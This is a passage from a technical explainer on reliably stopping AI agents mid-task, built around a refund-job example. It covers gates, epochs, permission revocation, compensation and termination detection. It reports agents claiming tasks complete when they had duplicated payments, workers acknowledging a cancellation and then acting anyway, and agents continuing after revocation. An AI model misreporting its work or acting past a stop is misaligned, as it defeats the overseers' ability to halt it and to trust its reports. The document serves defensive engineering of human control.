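| A person has rejected the effect | Refuses it, however often the agent tries | A payment after the manager said no |
| The effect needs approval and has no decision yet | Holds it | A payment from a parallel branch during the pause |
| None of these | Releases it | |

Because cancellation comes first, a manager can't accidentally release a refund by approving it after the user has stopped the run. A hold pauses only one effect, not the whole agent, so other branches can keep reading and calculating. They may make plans based on information that the manager's decision will change.

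To recognise a duplicate, SoundGate needs the same label each time the agent attempts the same effect, such as "refund for order 4121". If the harness creates a random label for each attempt, SoundGate treats a repeated refund as a new one. If two different refunds share a label, it wrongly blocks the second, but somebody will notice that mistake.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, leaks fell from 215 to none. SoundGate also blocked the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks, and it worked with Temporal's activities. As with Munirathinam's interceptor, these perfect scores follow largely from the design, since the wrapper can't act without a release. But they show that the wrapper fits real frameworks without changes to their code.

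A better test of SoundGate's usefulness is whether it interferes with normal work. Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with SoundGate and automatic approval. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent tried to make and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. A typical task took over half a minute. Twenty tasks are too few to detect a small effect on success rates. If SoundGate has to save each decision to disk before answering, the delay is usually about 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is negligible for a refund that takes 10 seconds.

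SoundGate saves its decisions, so its record of cancellations survives a crash. If the wrapper can't reach SoundGate, it doesn't act, so an outage halts payments. That is the right choice for refunds but would be a poor one for an agent that sends fire alarms.

Khan also checked the core logic with mathematical proofs and exhaustive searches. Although the gate is very small, these checks exposed two faults that ordinary tests had missed. With one fault, an agent could get a held effect released by resubmitting it without the approval requirement, and a later approval would release it again.

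### Every effect has to go through the gate

All of this works only if every effect passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a programmer forgets to wrap the shop's old payment tool, the tool still makes payments, and SoundGate does not detect them. Khan provides a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it can miss calls inside third-party libraries.

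Having the operating system enforce the condition is safer. On Linux, Khan confined the tools so that the only network address they could reach was SoundGate's. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error the first time it is used. A second restriction covered effects that don't use the network. It stopped a test tool from writing a file, contacting another local program or sharing memory with that program, all of which the tool could do without the restriction. Khan didn't build equivalents for Windows or macOS.

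The shop can get much of the same protection by giving the payment password only to the gate, so that an unwrapped tool can't make payments.

SoundGate also doesn't combine several effects into one. Some card payments have two phases, an authorisation that reserves the money and a capture that takes it. SoundGate checks each separately, so if it lets the authorisation through and someone then stops the run, the customer's money stays reserved until the shop cancels the authorisation.

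### Fixing the framework instead

Framework developers could also make their own stop controls reliable, but by Khan's reasoning about parallel branches, their options are limited. Suppose one branch is waiting for a manager's approval and another is about to send an email. The approval can't arrive until the framework has returned control to the program that asks the manager. If nothing delays the email until then, it goes out before the manager can answer. If the framework's scheduler delays it, the branches' effects no longer happen in parallel. The only other option is a gate, which works outside the schedule and checks the email just before it goes out.

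The gate could be part of the agent framework instead of a separate program. Every team using the framework would then get it without wrapping each tool. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK already avoid repeating completed work on their own, so built-in fixes are possible.

Khan prefers an external gate because a company may run several frameworks, and each would need its own fix, which a later update could undo. An external gate also keeps working when the framework's process has crashed or lost track of a thread. For a company with one framework and a few harmless tools, waiting for the developers' fix may be enough. For payments, an external check is worth having even if the framework is sound, because it adds so little overhead.

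### Revoking permissions throughout a task tree

A stop can also take away the permissions that an agent's work depends on. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent a capability, which is a record of what the agent may do, with which data, for what purpose and where it may send the results. An agent can pass on some or all of its permissions to a subagent but can't add any. Each capability also records which capability it came from.

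When someone revokes a capability, DelegateGuard revokes every capability derived from it. Before each action, it also checks that the whole chain back to the user is still valid. Tran-Truong and colleagues say this matters because many frameworks keep queues, so a worker "may wake after the orchestrator task has been canceled." In the refund job, revoking the parent's capability would block all four subagents, any helpers they had started and any worker that later tried to use their permissions.

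Each capability has only one parent, which helps when jobs share an agent. The fraud checker would have one capability from the refund job and another from the order job, so revoking the refund job's permissions would remove only the first. This works only if the fraud checker uses the right capability for each case.

In tests of DelegateGuard, two open models that had read malicious instructions proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these. Only one of the three attack types involved agents acting after a revocation; the others involved stolen data or excessive permissions. The researchers also prove that permissions alone can't prevent a leak to a recipient the agent is allowed to contact. Similarly, a permission check would let an agent refund a real customer the wrong amount until someone revoked the permission.

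Revoking a subagent's permission to pay blocks later payments only if the payment service checks that permission at every payment. If the service checks only at login, the subagent can keep paying until it logs out.

### Three ways to stop a machine

A fence prevents new effects but doesn't determine what should happen to a half-finished refund. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, provides useful vocabulary for this by defining three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot owners. The last column applies them to the refund job.

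| Category | What the machine does | What the refund job would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Raise the epoch and kill the subagents immediately |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Let each subagent complete or abandon its current refund, then raise the epoch and end the subagents |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Pause the subagents but leave them able to pay |

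Cutting a machine's power doesn't always stop it immediately. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a manual for its motor drives, warns people to stay out of the area while the machine coasts to a halt. Refund 121 similarly continued after the stop command because it had already passed the fence.

In a category 1 stop, the power stays on because the machine needs it to brake. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from an ABB robot manual, describes a controller that brakes with the motors and cuts the power after about a second. A refund subagent needs longer, such as the 15 seconds suggested earlier.

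According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency, but category 2 is only for changing a machine's operating mode. This seems to count against pausing everything and then asking the user, since a paused subagent can still make a payment if something resumes it.

But the standard is about power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine, so the computer that controls them can stay on. An agent's nearest equivalent to an actuator is its payment tool, so the harness can pause the subagents, keep their conversations in memory and raise the epoch. A subagent that then resumes by mistake can still reason but can't make payments, so the user can take an hour to answer without risking another refund.

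### When finishing is safer than stopping

Schneider Electric notes that a risk assessment determines which stop categories a machine needs. An agent's builder has to make a similar assessment for each kind of action, because an immediate stop sometimes does the most harm.

Suppose a customer has returned an $80 pair of boots and wants a $90 pair instead. A subagent charges $90 for the new pair and then refunds the $80. If the harness kills the subagent between these two steps, the customer has paid $170 for one pair of boots. Letting the subagent run for another five seconds costs the shop only the $80 it already owes.

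A fence does the same damage as a kill here if the epoch goes up between the charge and the refund, because the payment service refuses a refund that carries the old number. The shop can avoid this by having the payment service treat the exchange as a single unit, so that once the charge has passed the fence, the matching refund may pass too, even after a stop. The builder could also issue the refund before the charge, so that the shop, not the customer, loses money if the exchange is interrupted.

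These units have to be small, and the builder has to define them in advance. If a subagent could decide during a stop that its remaining work belonged together, it could justify finishing the whole queue.

### Offsetting what has already happened

By second 300, the shop has paid 120 refunds. If they were wrong, the shop needs to offset them with new actions, which is called compensation. In the 1980s, database researchers developed a systematic way to do this, called a saga. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a saga as a long transaction split into smaller ones, each paired with an action that compensates for it. If the saga fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed transactions, normally in reverse order.

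For a returned jacket, the steps and their compensating actions might be:

| Step | Compensating action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as returned | Reopen the order | Very little |
| Add the jacket to the stock list | Take it off the list | Another customer may have bought it |
| Refund $30 to the card | Charge the card $30 | The card may have expired, or the customer may refuse |
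| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has already read the first email |

If the stop arrives after the refund but before the email, the saga would charge the card, take the jacket off the list and reopen the order. It could instead send the email, which is better if the refund was correct. The stop command doesn't show which the user wants.

Some refunds on the list are harder to reverse than others. If a customer chose store credit and hasn't spent it, the shop can withdraw it. A refund to a card is harder to reverse because the shop probably needs the customer's agreement to charge the card again. If the credit is spent or the customer can't be reached, the shop may have to accept the loss. The 76 waiting refunds don't need to be reversed, which is the main advantage of stopping early.

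Some compensating actions need preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that save what they need to reverse an action before performing it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first makes a copy, because the data can't be reconstructed afterwards. *CoAgent* lists payments and emails to outsiders among the few actions that can't be reversed, and delays them until agents earlier in the order have finished.

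*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, sorting effects by whether it can undo or delay them. It carries out reversible effects, such as a hotel booking, immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It holds back emails and money transfers until everything they depend on has succeeded, so if someone stops the job before then, there is no email or transfer to undo. In a test of 1,000 emails, Atomix sent all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones, although this depends on the builder having labelled emails as irreversible.

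Compensation on its own did poorly in another of their tests. They made 30% of tool calls fail during 30 shop tasks from τ-bench and counted how many tasks ended correctly with nothing left over. The rate was 57% with Atomix. Restoring saved checkpoints worked about as well, at 53%, but a system that relied on sagas reached at most 7%. Tool calls would fail far less often in a real shop, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

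If the shop held every refund until the end, it would have paid nobody at second 300, and the user could cancel all 200 refunds. But customers would wait longer, and the money would then go out in one burst, too fast for anyone to stop. Holding refunds in batches of 20 would be a reasonable compromise, because someone could check each batch before releasing it.

The Five-Plane paper proposes that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it. That seems reasonable for deleting a half-written report but too broad for refunding 120 customers, where the agent should ask first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that shows the user a preview of the steps it would restore and marks those it can't offset automatically. Any compensation the user approves must run under a new epoch, or the fence will reject it along with the old refunds.

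### Working on a copy

For files, an agent can avoid compensation by working on a copy. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system for this. The agent works in a branch, which looks like an ordinary folder but stores only the files the agent has changed. If the work succeeds, BranchFS applies all the changes to the original files at once. If someone stops the agent, BranchFS discards the branch and the original files stay as they were.

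A branch suits the agent that was replacing the shop's price list, because a stop halfway through would leave all the old prices in place. Creating a branch took only about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and discarding a megabyte of changes took less than one millisecond. Reading files was slower, though, at 19% of the normal speed in the basic mode and 82% in a faster one.

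Wang and Zheng designed branches for agents that try several solutions at once and keep the best. When the first branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others. Four subagents working on parts of the same job would therefore need to share one branch for the whole job. If each had its own, the first to commit would invalidate the work of the other three. The original folder also becomes read-only while branches exist, so a job that runs for hours could block the shop's other agents.

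BranchFS doesn't end the programs running in a discarded branch. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would do this, but they haven't built it. Discarding a branch also doesn't reverse anything outside the file system. If a script in the branch has paid a refund, discarding the branch erases the shop's record of the payment but doesn't recover the money. The shop should therefore keep payment records outside the branch, in the payment service.

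### What must hold before the job resumes

Suppose the user finds that the refunds were correct after all and wants the job to continue. The 120 completed refunds and the 76 waiting ones are straightforward, but the 4 that were in progress are risky because a new subagent might pay them again.

Checking with the payment company helps but isn't always enough. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services that charged customers, sent emails and opened support tickets, and made some requests fail in misleading ways. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the strongest models checked for the result before retrying and almost never repeated the action. When the original request was still on its way, the same models repeated the action in 56% of cases.

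Better reasoning wouldn't have solved this, because the agent can't tell a failed request from a delayed one. Suppose it gets no reply to refund 121. The refund has either failed for good or been delayed and will go through in ten minutes. Until then, every check gives the same result in both cases. If the agent stops waiting and sends the refund again, it is right in the first case but pays twice in the second. It could wait until the longest possible delay has passed, but few services state what that is.

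An idempotency key, a label that the shop attaches to a payment request, solves the problem. If the payment company receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The resumed job can then resend refund 121 with its old key, whether or not the first attempt went through. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. When the harness attached the keys instead, 99% of runs carried out every action exactly once.

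The harness should therefore create the key when it queues a refund and store it in the queue, so that a replacement subagent uses the same key. It also shouldn't rely on the agents to report duplicates, because in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Keys can expire during a long stop. Stripe, a payment company, may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. If the user stops the job on Friday and resumes it on Monday, the old key may no longer prevent a duplicate refund. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) gives the general rule that the longest possible delay between two attempts must fit within the key's lifetime. After a stop longer than that, the shop has to look up each of the 4 refunds in the payment company's records before sending it again. By then, a delayed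 request has very probably arrived or failed.

Corrections need similar care. Suppose refund 121 was for $40 and should have been $25. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses an idempotency key with a different amount. A new key avoids the error, but the customer could then receive both amounts, so the shop first has to find out whether the $40 refund went through.

Until it knows, it should keep the refund marked as unknown. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) applies this rule to permissions that an agent has reserved for an action, so a timeout or missing reply must not free them for other use. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) does the same with spending limits. If the refund job has a budget, the 4 uncertain refunds should count as spent.

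The resumed job also needs the new epoch. The harness writes 8 on the requests that should continue, but only after a person has lifted the stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of number from an idempotency key. The key shows whether two requests are for the same payment, while the epoch shows whether the sender still has authority to make it. Without the key, a new subagent could pay refund 121 twice. The epoch prevents an old subagent from resuming and paying a refund that the user has since removed from the list.

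The information behind each refund may also be out of date. While the job was on hold, a clerk may have refunded a customer by hand, and that payment would have a different key or none. Each subagent should therefore reread the order before paying instead of relying on what it had worked out before the stop.

Finally, someone has to decide that the reason for the stop no longer applies. Perez describes how Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a government order prompted by a method of bypassing its safeguards. It restored full access only after training a filter to block that method. Similarly, if the shop's refunds stopped because of a wrong exchange rate, the user can correct the rate, release five refunds and check the amounts before releasing the rest.

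## Confirming that everything has stopped

A fence blocks late payments, but the user also wants to know when it is safe to stop watching. Stopped work is quiescent when nothing covered by the stop can have further effects. This is hard to confirm because the signs a harness can easily check often appear while work is still going on.

### Four signs that prove too little

An acknowledgement shows only that a request arrived. The payment company's server might acknowledge a request to cancel refund 121 while a thread it started earlier still pays the refund.

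An exited process can't do anything more itself, but it may have left work elsewhere, such as the email scheduled for the next morning.

Revoking a credential may not stop a request that has already passed its permission check. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) demonstrates this with Kafka, which stores streams of records on servers called brokers. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after its permission check, then withdrew the sender's permission. Every broker applied the change, so the first version of the paper's model treated the revocation as complete. The paused request then resumed and wrote its record. The corrected version adds a gate that blocks new uses of the permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before reporting that the revocation is complete.

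An empty queue shows only that no work is waiting in it. Santos-Grueiro also found that NATS, a messaging system, can report no stored or pending messages while a worker that has already received a message can still publish its result.

Each of these signs covers one place where work can be. A harness that checks these places one at a time can miss work that moves between them during the check.

### Termination detection

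Computer scientists have studied this problem, called termination detection, since the 1970s. *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979) considers machines that delegate subtasks to their neighbours, which may delegate them further, much as agents do. According to *Termination Detection*, a teaching page by K. Mani Chandy on Distributed Algorithms, such a computation has terminated when every agent is idle and no message is in transit. An idle agent can start again only when it receives a message, so no agent can start again after that point.

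A simple poll checks whether the agents are idle but misses messages still in transit. Suppose the four refund subagents are allowed to finish their current refunds after the stop. At second 302, subagent 2 sends a doubtful refund to the fraud checker, but the network delays the message by four seconds. All four subagents have finished by second 305. If the harness polls them and the fraud checker then, all five correctly reply that they are idle. The message arrives at second 306, and the fraud checker starts work that could end in a payment.

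Counting messages would catch this case, since the agents have sent one message and received none. But a poll takes time, so the totals can match by accident:

1. At second 305.9, the fraud checker reports that it is idle and has sent and received nothing.
2. At second 306, it receives the delayed message and sends a note to a record-keeping agent, which files the note and goes idle.
3. At second 306.2, the record keeper reports one message received, and subagent 2 reports one sent.

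The totals are now one sent and one received, and every agent has reported that it is idle, but the fraud checker is working. *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2021) describes one remedy, which is to repeat the poll until the two totals match and haven't changed since the previous round. Chandy's page instead describes comparing the counts for each pair of agents, which would show one message sent from subagent 2 to the fraud checker and none received.

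### Credit recovery on the refund job

Credit recovery detects the end of a job without polling. Shing-Tsaan Huang and Mattern (1989), in *Global Quiescence Detection Based on Credit Distribution and Recovery*, proposed it independently. The job starts with a credit of 1, and three rules apply:

- An agent that sends a message attaches part of its credit to it.
- An agent that receives a message adds the attached credit to its own.
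- An agent that becomes idle returns all its credit to the harness.

The job is over when the harness has all the credit back. Until then, the missing credit is with an agent that is still working or a message still in transit.

In the refund job, the parent gives each of the four subagents a credit of 1/4. The table covers the same events as the poll, assuming the harness has already withdrawn the 76 waiting refunds and the email.

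| Second | What happens | Back at the harness | With the subagents | In transit | With the fraud checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | The stop arrives | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 301 | Subagent 1 finishes and returns 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 302 | Subagent 2 sends the doubtful refund with half its credit | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 303 | Subagent 2 finishes and returns its other 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
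| 305 | Subagents 3 and 4 finish and return 1/4 each | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 306 | The fraud checker receives the message | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 309 | The fraud checker finishes and returns 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At second 305, when the poll found every agent idle, the harness has only 7/8 of the credit, so something is unfinished. If the network delays a message that returns credit, the harness confirms the end late but never too early.

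Queued and scheduled work needs to carry credit, just as agents and their messages do. Otherwise, the harness could recover all the credit while 76 refunds were still in the queue and the email was still scheduled. Adding an item to a queue or schedule therefore has to count as sending a message, and the harness should recover that credit only when it withdraws the item.

Repeated halving also eventually produces fractions too small for a computer to store, and rounding can cause a false result even sooner. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴ rounds to 1, so after 54 halvings the harness could declare the job finished while a message is still on its way. Exact fractions avoid this rounding error. Bosilca and colleagues explain that Mattern suggested using only powers of one half and storing the exponent.

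Dijkstra and Scholten used return signals instead of credit, with one signal eventually sent back for every message. An agent may return most signals at any time, but it holds back the signal for the message that first woke it until it is idle and has received signals for all its own messages. If subagent 2 woke the fraud checker and subagent 3 then sent it another case, the checker could signal subagent 3 early but would have to delay its signal to subagent 2. Once the parent has received a signal for every message it sent, the job is over. This works even when several agents share a helper, so the agents don't have to form a tree.

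### When an agent crashes

If subagent 3 crashes while holding its 1/4, the harness never recovers the whole credit. The harness could assume after a while that the subagent is gone, but the subagent might restart and continue. Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, in *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, proved that no method can detect termination reliably unless it can tell a temporary crash from a permanent one. Suppose a detector waits an hour after the last active agent crashes and then announces that the job is over. During that hour, the detector has the same information whether the crash is temporary or permanent, so it makes the same announcement either way. If the agent recovers a minute later, the announcement is wrong.

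Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026) state in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* that a reliable method for confirming that everything has stopped generally needs a perfect failure detector, even when crashed agents never come back. Such a detector notices every crash and never mistakes a slow agent for a crashed one. Engineers can build one if they know the longest time that a message or computation can take, but a call to a language model or another company's server seldom has a known time limit.

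A fence makes this less of a problem, because even if subagent 3 restarted, it couldn't pay anyone. The harness then only has to prove that every service the subagent could use will reject its requests, not that the subagent has stopped.

### Stopping one source of authority

Zhu and Wang (2026) build on this idea in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* with what they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, so the user's approval of the refund job is one root and the approval of the order job is another. The aim is to show that the refund job's authority can't cause any new effect, while the order job continues.

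The paper's main example is a worker shared by two roots, A and B, like the shop's fraud checker. Before the stop, work under A has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with another company. The controller then receives an acknowledgement of its cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited. Even after all three signs that the work has stopped, the worker can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a real effect. Killing the worker would also end B's work, but leaving it running could let it continue A's work because it still has permission from B.

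Their protocol handles this in five steps:

1. **Make the cut.** The controller permanently retires A's current epoch. In the same transaction, it fixes a list of every agent, provider and channel that A's work could use, and of every message already sent under A. Nobody can issue new permissions under the old epoch, but work that already has permission can continue for now.
2. **Install the fences.** Each provider starts refusing A's old epoch at the point where it accepts an effect. It issues a receipt for each effect that it accepted between the cut and its fence, or that was still open when the cut came.
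3. **Deal with the remaining work.** Each unfinished item must end, lose its ability to cause effects or move to another valid authority. Moving it to B requires a new permission check and can't change or widen what the item does.
4. **Account for the messages.** Every message between providers has its own ID. The controller matches each one with a single outcome: the receiver accepted it into a known piece of work, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
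5. **Combine the evidence.** Each provider sends a signed report, and a separate verifier checks them together.

The fourth step prevents the error that occurred in the poll. A provider can send a message and then truthfully report that it has finished, while the recipient truthfully reports that it has nothing to do because the message hasn't arrived yet. Matching IDs also prevents two different messages from cancelling each other out, as they could if only totals were compared.

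The protocol also covers work that needs approval from both A and B, which VERA's rule didn't. Such work can't continue under B alone.

### Three verdicts

The verifier returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | What it means | Example in the refund job |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and the stopped authority can't cause a new effect | Every fence is in place, and every refund and message has a known outcome |
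| Not quiescent | The evidence shows that something is still open | The fraud checker still has an unfinished refund case |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The email company hasn't confirmed the cancellation |

If the fraud checker has an open case and the email company has not responded, the verdict is "not quiescent", because known unfinished work takes precedence over missing evidence.

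A quiescent verdict doesn't undo anything. If the payment company accepted a refund before the fence, the money may still take days to reach the customer's account. Zhu and Wang count that transfer as part of the accepted refund, so a message to the user should mention the pending transfer.

Tests of the protocol used a local program that records harmless actions instead of making payments. In the main tests, a separate worker process scheduled an action before the controller intervened. The worker acknowledged a cancellation and then submitted the action anyway.

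| What the controller did | Runs | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Also made the cut, but installed no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | Refused both times |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second process still holding records from before the cut | 1 | Refused |

The cut alone failed because it blocked only new permissions, and the worker already had one. The worker otherwise behaved the same way, so the fence explains the difference.

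Ten further cases tested other rules. The program returned "indeterminate" for two with missing evidence and "not quiescent" for two with work known to be unfinished. In another, the work moved successfully from A to B. All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. These tests show that the program follows its rules, but they involved no real payment company, email service or agent framework.

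### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that their verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent", provided that certain conditions hold. The main ones are:

- The list made at the cut includes every route by which the stopped authority could cause an effect.
- Every provider checks its fence before accepting an effect and keeps a complete record of what it accepted earlier.
- Every piece of work has a record of the authority it is using, and every message between providers has a unique ID.
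- Nobody can forge the records, and a crash can't erase them or reopen something that was closed.

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. If a known provider gives no evidence, the verifier returns "indeterminate". But if a programmer forgot to list the shop's old payment tool, the verifier won't check it and could return "quiescent" while the tool is still paying customers. The researchers also assume that the providers are honest.

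A quiescent verdict also requires that every provider eventually respond and that the remaining work and messages be finite. If a provider never recovers, the verdict may stay "indeterminate" forever. Existing protocols don't supply most of the necessary evidence, since MCP and A2A guarantee only an attempt to cancel.

### Revocation at tool gateways

A study from October 2026 measured what happens when a system accepts weaker evidence. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, two of whom also worked on VERA, examined gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permissions before passing its calls to a tool. Gateways often keep their own copies of permissions, so each one has to learn about a revocation. The researchers define six levels of evidence:

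| Level | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer of the permission has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a notice about it |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and saved the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the permission and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect came through any gateway during a set period |

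They count a revocation as complete only with C0, C4 and C5. The levels in between show progress, but a notice can get stuck after the receiver has saved it.

The main experiment used 16 machines, including two receivers that each passed notices to four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and saved every notice, so the revocation reached C3, but its four gateways never received it. They let through 112 of the 225 test calls, and all 112 took effect. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the connection worked, the gateways refused every call.

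The 112 calls were those assigned to the cut-off gateways, so the result doesn't measure how often such faults occur. It shows that an acknowledgement and a saved notice can both look correct while half the gateways are still open.

The researchers then tested a live agent, powered by GPT-4.1 mini, on ten tasks with files and databases. They revoked its permission after its first tool call and let it choose what to do next. They ran each version 20 times.

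| How far the revocation got | Later calls | Calls allowed | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateways enforced it (C4) | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| The receiver saved it, but the gateways didn't enforce it (C3) | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The totals differ partly because the agent made far fewer calls once the gateway began refusing them. In five of the 40 runs, it made no calls after the revocation, so those runs didn't test it. The agent completed few of its tasks, and the experiment used a single, fairly old model. The counts can't predict the damage in a real company, but they show that an agent can keep changing files and databases after the revocation has apparently succeeded.

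Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight scenarios. The revocation was complete in only one of them. Accepting C3 as proof gave seven false reports of completion. Accepting C4 gave five, because it ignored effects that had already happened and periods that hadn't ended. The full rule gave none, though the researchers had designed the scenarios around it.

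C5 is also limited, because seeing no effects for five minutes doesn't rule out an email scheduled for the next morning. The observation period has to cover any scheduled work, or the harness needs direct evidence that the work can no longer run.

### When one provider gives no evidence

Suppose the payment company has accounted for every refund, but the email company hasn't answered the cancellation request after 60 seconds. As with a lost reply about a payment, the harness can't tell from the silence whether the request succeeded. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can determine this if a provider offers neither a complete list of its work nor a working fence.

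A timeout therefore can't count as success. It means only that the harness has waited long enough, not that the email company has done anything. If the harness reported every timeout as "stopped", it would be most likely to give false reassurance during an outage, when cancellations are most likely to get lost.

If the provider enforces a deadline, however, a delayed request can be presumed dead once the deadline passes. For example, the payment company might refuse any request more than two minutes old. The harness must account for any difference between the two companies' clocks, and the rule must cover every copy of the request.

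The harness can still stop waiting and give the user an answer. It should report what it has confirmed, what it hasn't, what might still happen and when. For example, it could say, "The refunds have stopped. 122 were paid, 2 were refused and 76 were withdrawn. The export has ended. I couldn't confirm that tomorrow's 8:00 email is cancelled, so it may still go out. You can cancel it from your email account, and I'll keep checking."

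This is more useful than "Stopping…", which gives the user nothing to do, or "Stopped", which may be false. The overall status should stay "not confirmed" until the email company provides evidence, even though the refunds are settled. If an answer arrives at midnight, the harness can update the status. If none has arrived an hour before the email is due, it should alert someone who can log in to the email company's system or phone its support line.

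## Writing a specification for stopping

A stop specification is a short document that states in advance what each stop command must end, how quickly, and who may restart the work. The laws and standards that Perez examined do not settle most of this, so the agent's owner, which is the shop in the refund job, has to decide it.

### Seven decisions, in order

1. List everything a run can start. Subagents, tool calls and scripts are the obvious entries. Zhu and Wang also count timers, retries, reservations, login credentials and webhooks, which are addresses that other companies' systems call when something happens. For each entry, record where it runs, what it can change and how to end it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats subagents that outlive their terminated supervisor as a sign that the company isn't tracking its agents properly. The list also needs a line for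 work that no command can reach.

2. Name the stop commands and give each one a scope. "Stop this job" is a better name than "abort" because it tells the user what will end. If a program sends the command without a job number, the harness should return an error instead of guessing.

3. Fix what a bare "stop" does. In the refund job, it puts everything that the user's request started on hold, then asks what to cancel. The specification should also list the phrases that count as a bare "stop".

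4. Choose the force and the grace period for each kind of work. This depends on how long one action takes, what an interruption leaves half done, and whether the harness can find out afterwards what happened. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for agent systems, follow the same order. When someone withdraws an agent's authority, the system first stops new work, then cancels or contains each running action according to its side effects.

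5. Name who may issue each command, including programs. In Nous Research's Hermes, a plugin can cancel a subagent only with a valid handle, which it receives when it starts the subagent. The owner also has to decide what happens to work that nobody clearly owns. OpenClaw leaves such a subagent alone, reports that it found but didn't kill it, and carries on with the others. That protects other people's work, but a payment service should refuse any request without a valid job number.

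6. Set separate time limits for blocking new effects, for cleanup and for the final report. Sharma and Shah call in a person if the withdrawal of authority takes longer than its declared limit, and a stop should do the same.

7. Decide what the harness reports and what permits the job to resume. The model needs an accurate report as much as the user does. Joshi describes a stop that closed an approval request, after which the harness told the model "denied, do not retry". A resumed refund agent could then skip that customer as if a manager had refused the refund. For a repeating task, Yan recommends showing how often it has run and what will end it. Permission to resume is a separate matter. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), cancelling part of an agent's work doesn't entitle the agent to continue with the rest. It needs a new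 check of its authority against the current rules and data.

### Rules that a test can check

No test can fail a rule such as "stop promptly". Khan's four conditions are a better model, because the record of a run either meets each one or breaks it. Writing rules in that form takes a few symbols:

- *S* is the work in scope, meaning everything that carries the job's number and its epoch at the time of the stop, including anything that this work creates later.
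- *C* is the set of cleanup steps that the specification allows.
- *O* is all other work.
- *A* is the time when the harness accepts the stop by saving it to disk.
- *F* is the time when a service starts refusing effects from *S*. Each service has its own *F*.
- *R* is the time when the harness reports that the job has stopped.
- *L* is the time limit for that report.

| Rule | In symbols |
|---|---|
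| 1. Nothing in scope starts, or creates other work, after the harness accepts the stop | start(*w*) < *A* for every *w* in *S*, except the steps in *C* |
| 2. No service accepts an effect from the stopped work once its fence is up | accept(*e*) < *F* for every effect *e* of *S* |
| 3. No effect lands after the report | land(*e*) < *R* for every effect *e* of *S* |
| 4. Other work continues | The stop doesn't cancel, pause or block any *w* in *O* |
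| 5. The user gets an answer in time | By *A* + *L*, the harness reports "stopped" or "unknown", or names what is still running |
| 6. Stopped work doesn't restart by itself | Only an authorised person can give work from *S* a new epoch |

The harness can enforce rule 1 only if it checks the database record that the stop changes before every start. Rule 3 goes further than rule 2 because a refund accepted just before *F* may go through a second later.

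Khan's conditions only forbid things and deliberately don't require that a held effect ever get a decision. A harness that froze every agent in the shop forever would satisfy rules 1 to 3 as well, as long as it never reported a stop too early, but rules 4 and 5 exclude such a harness.

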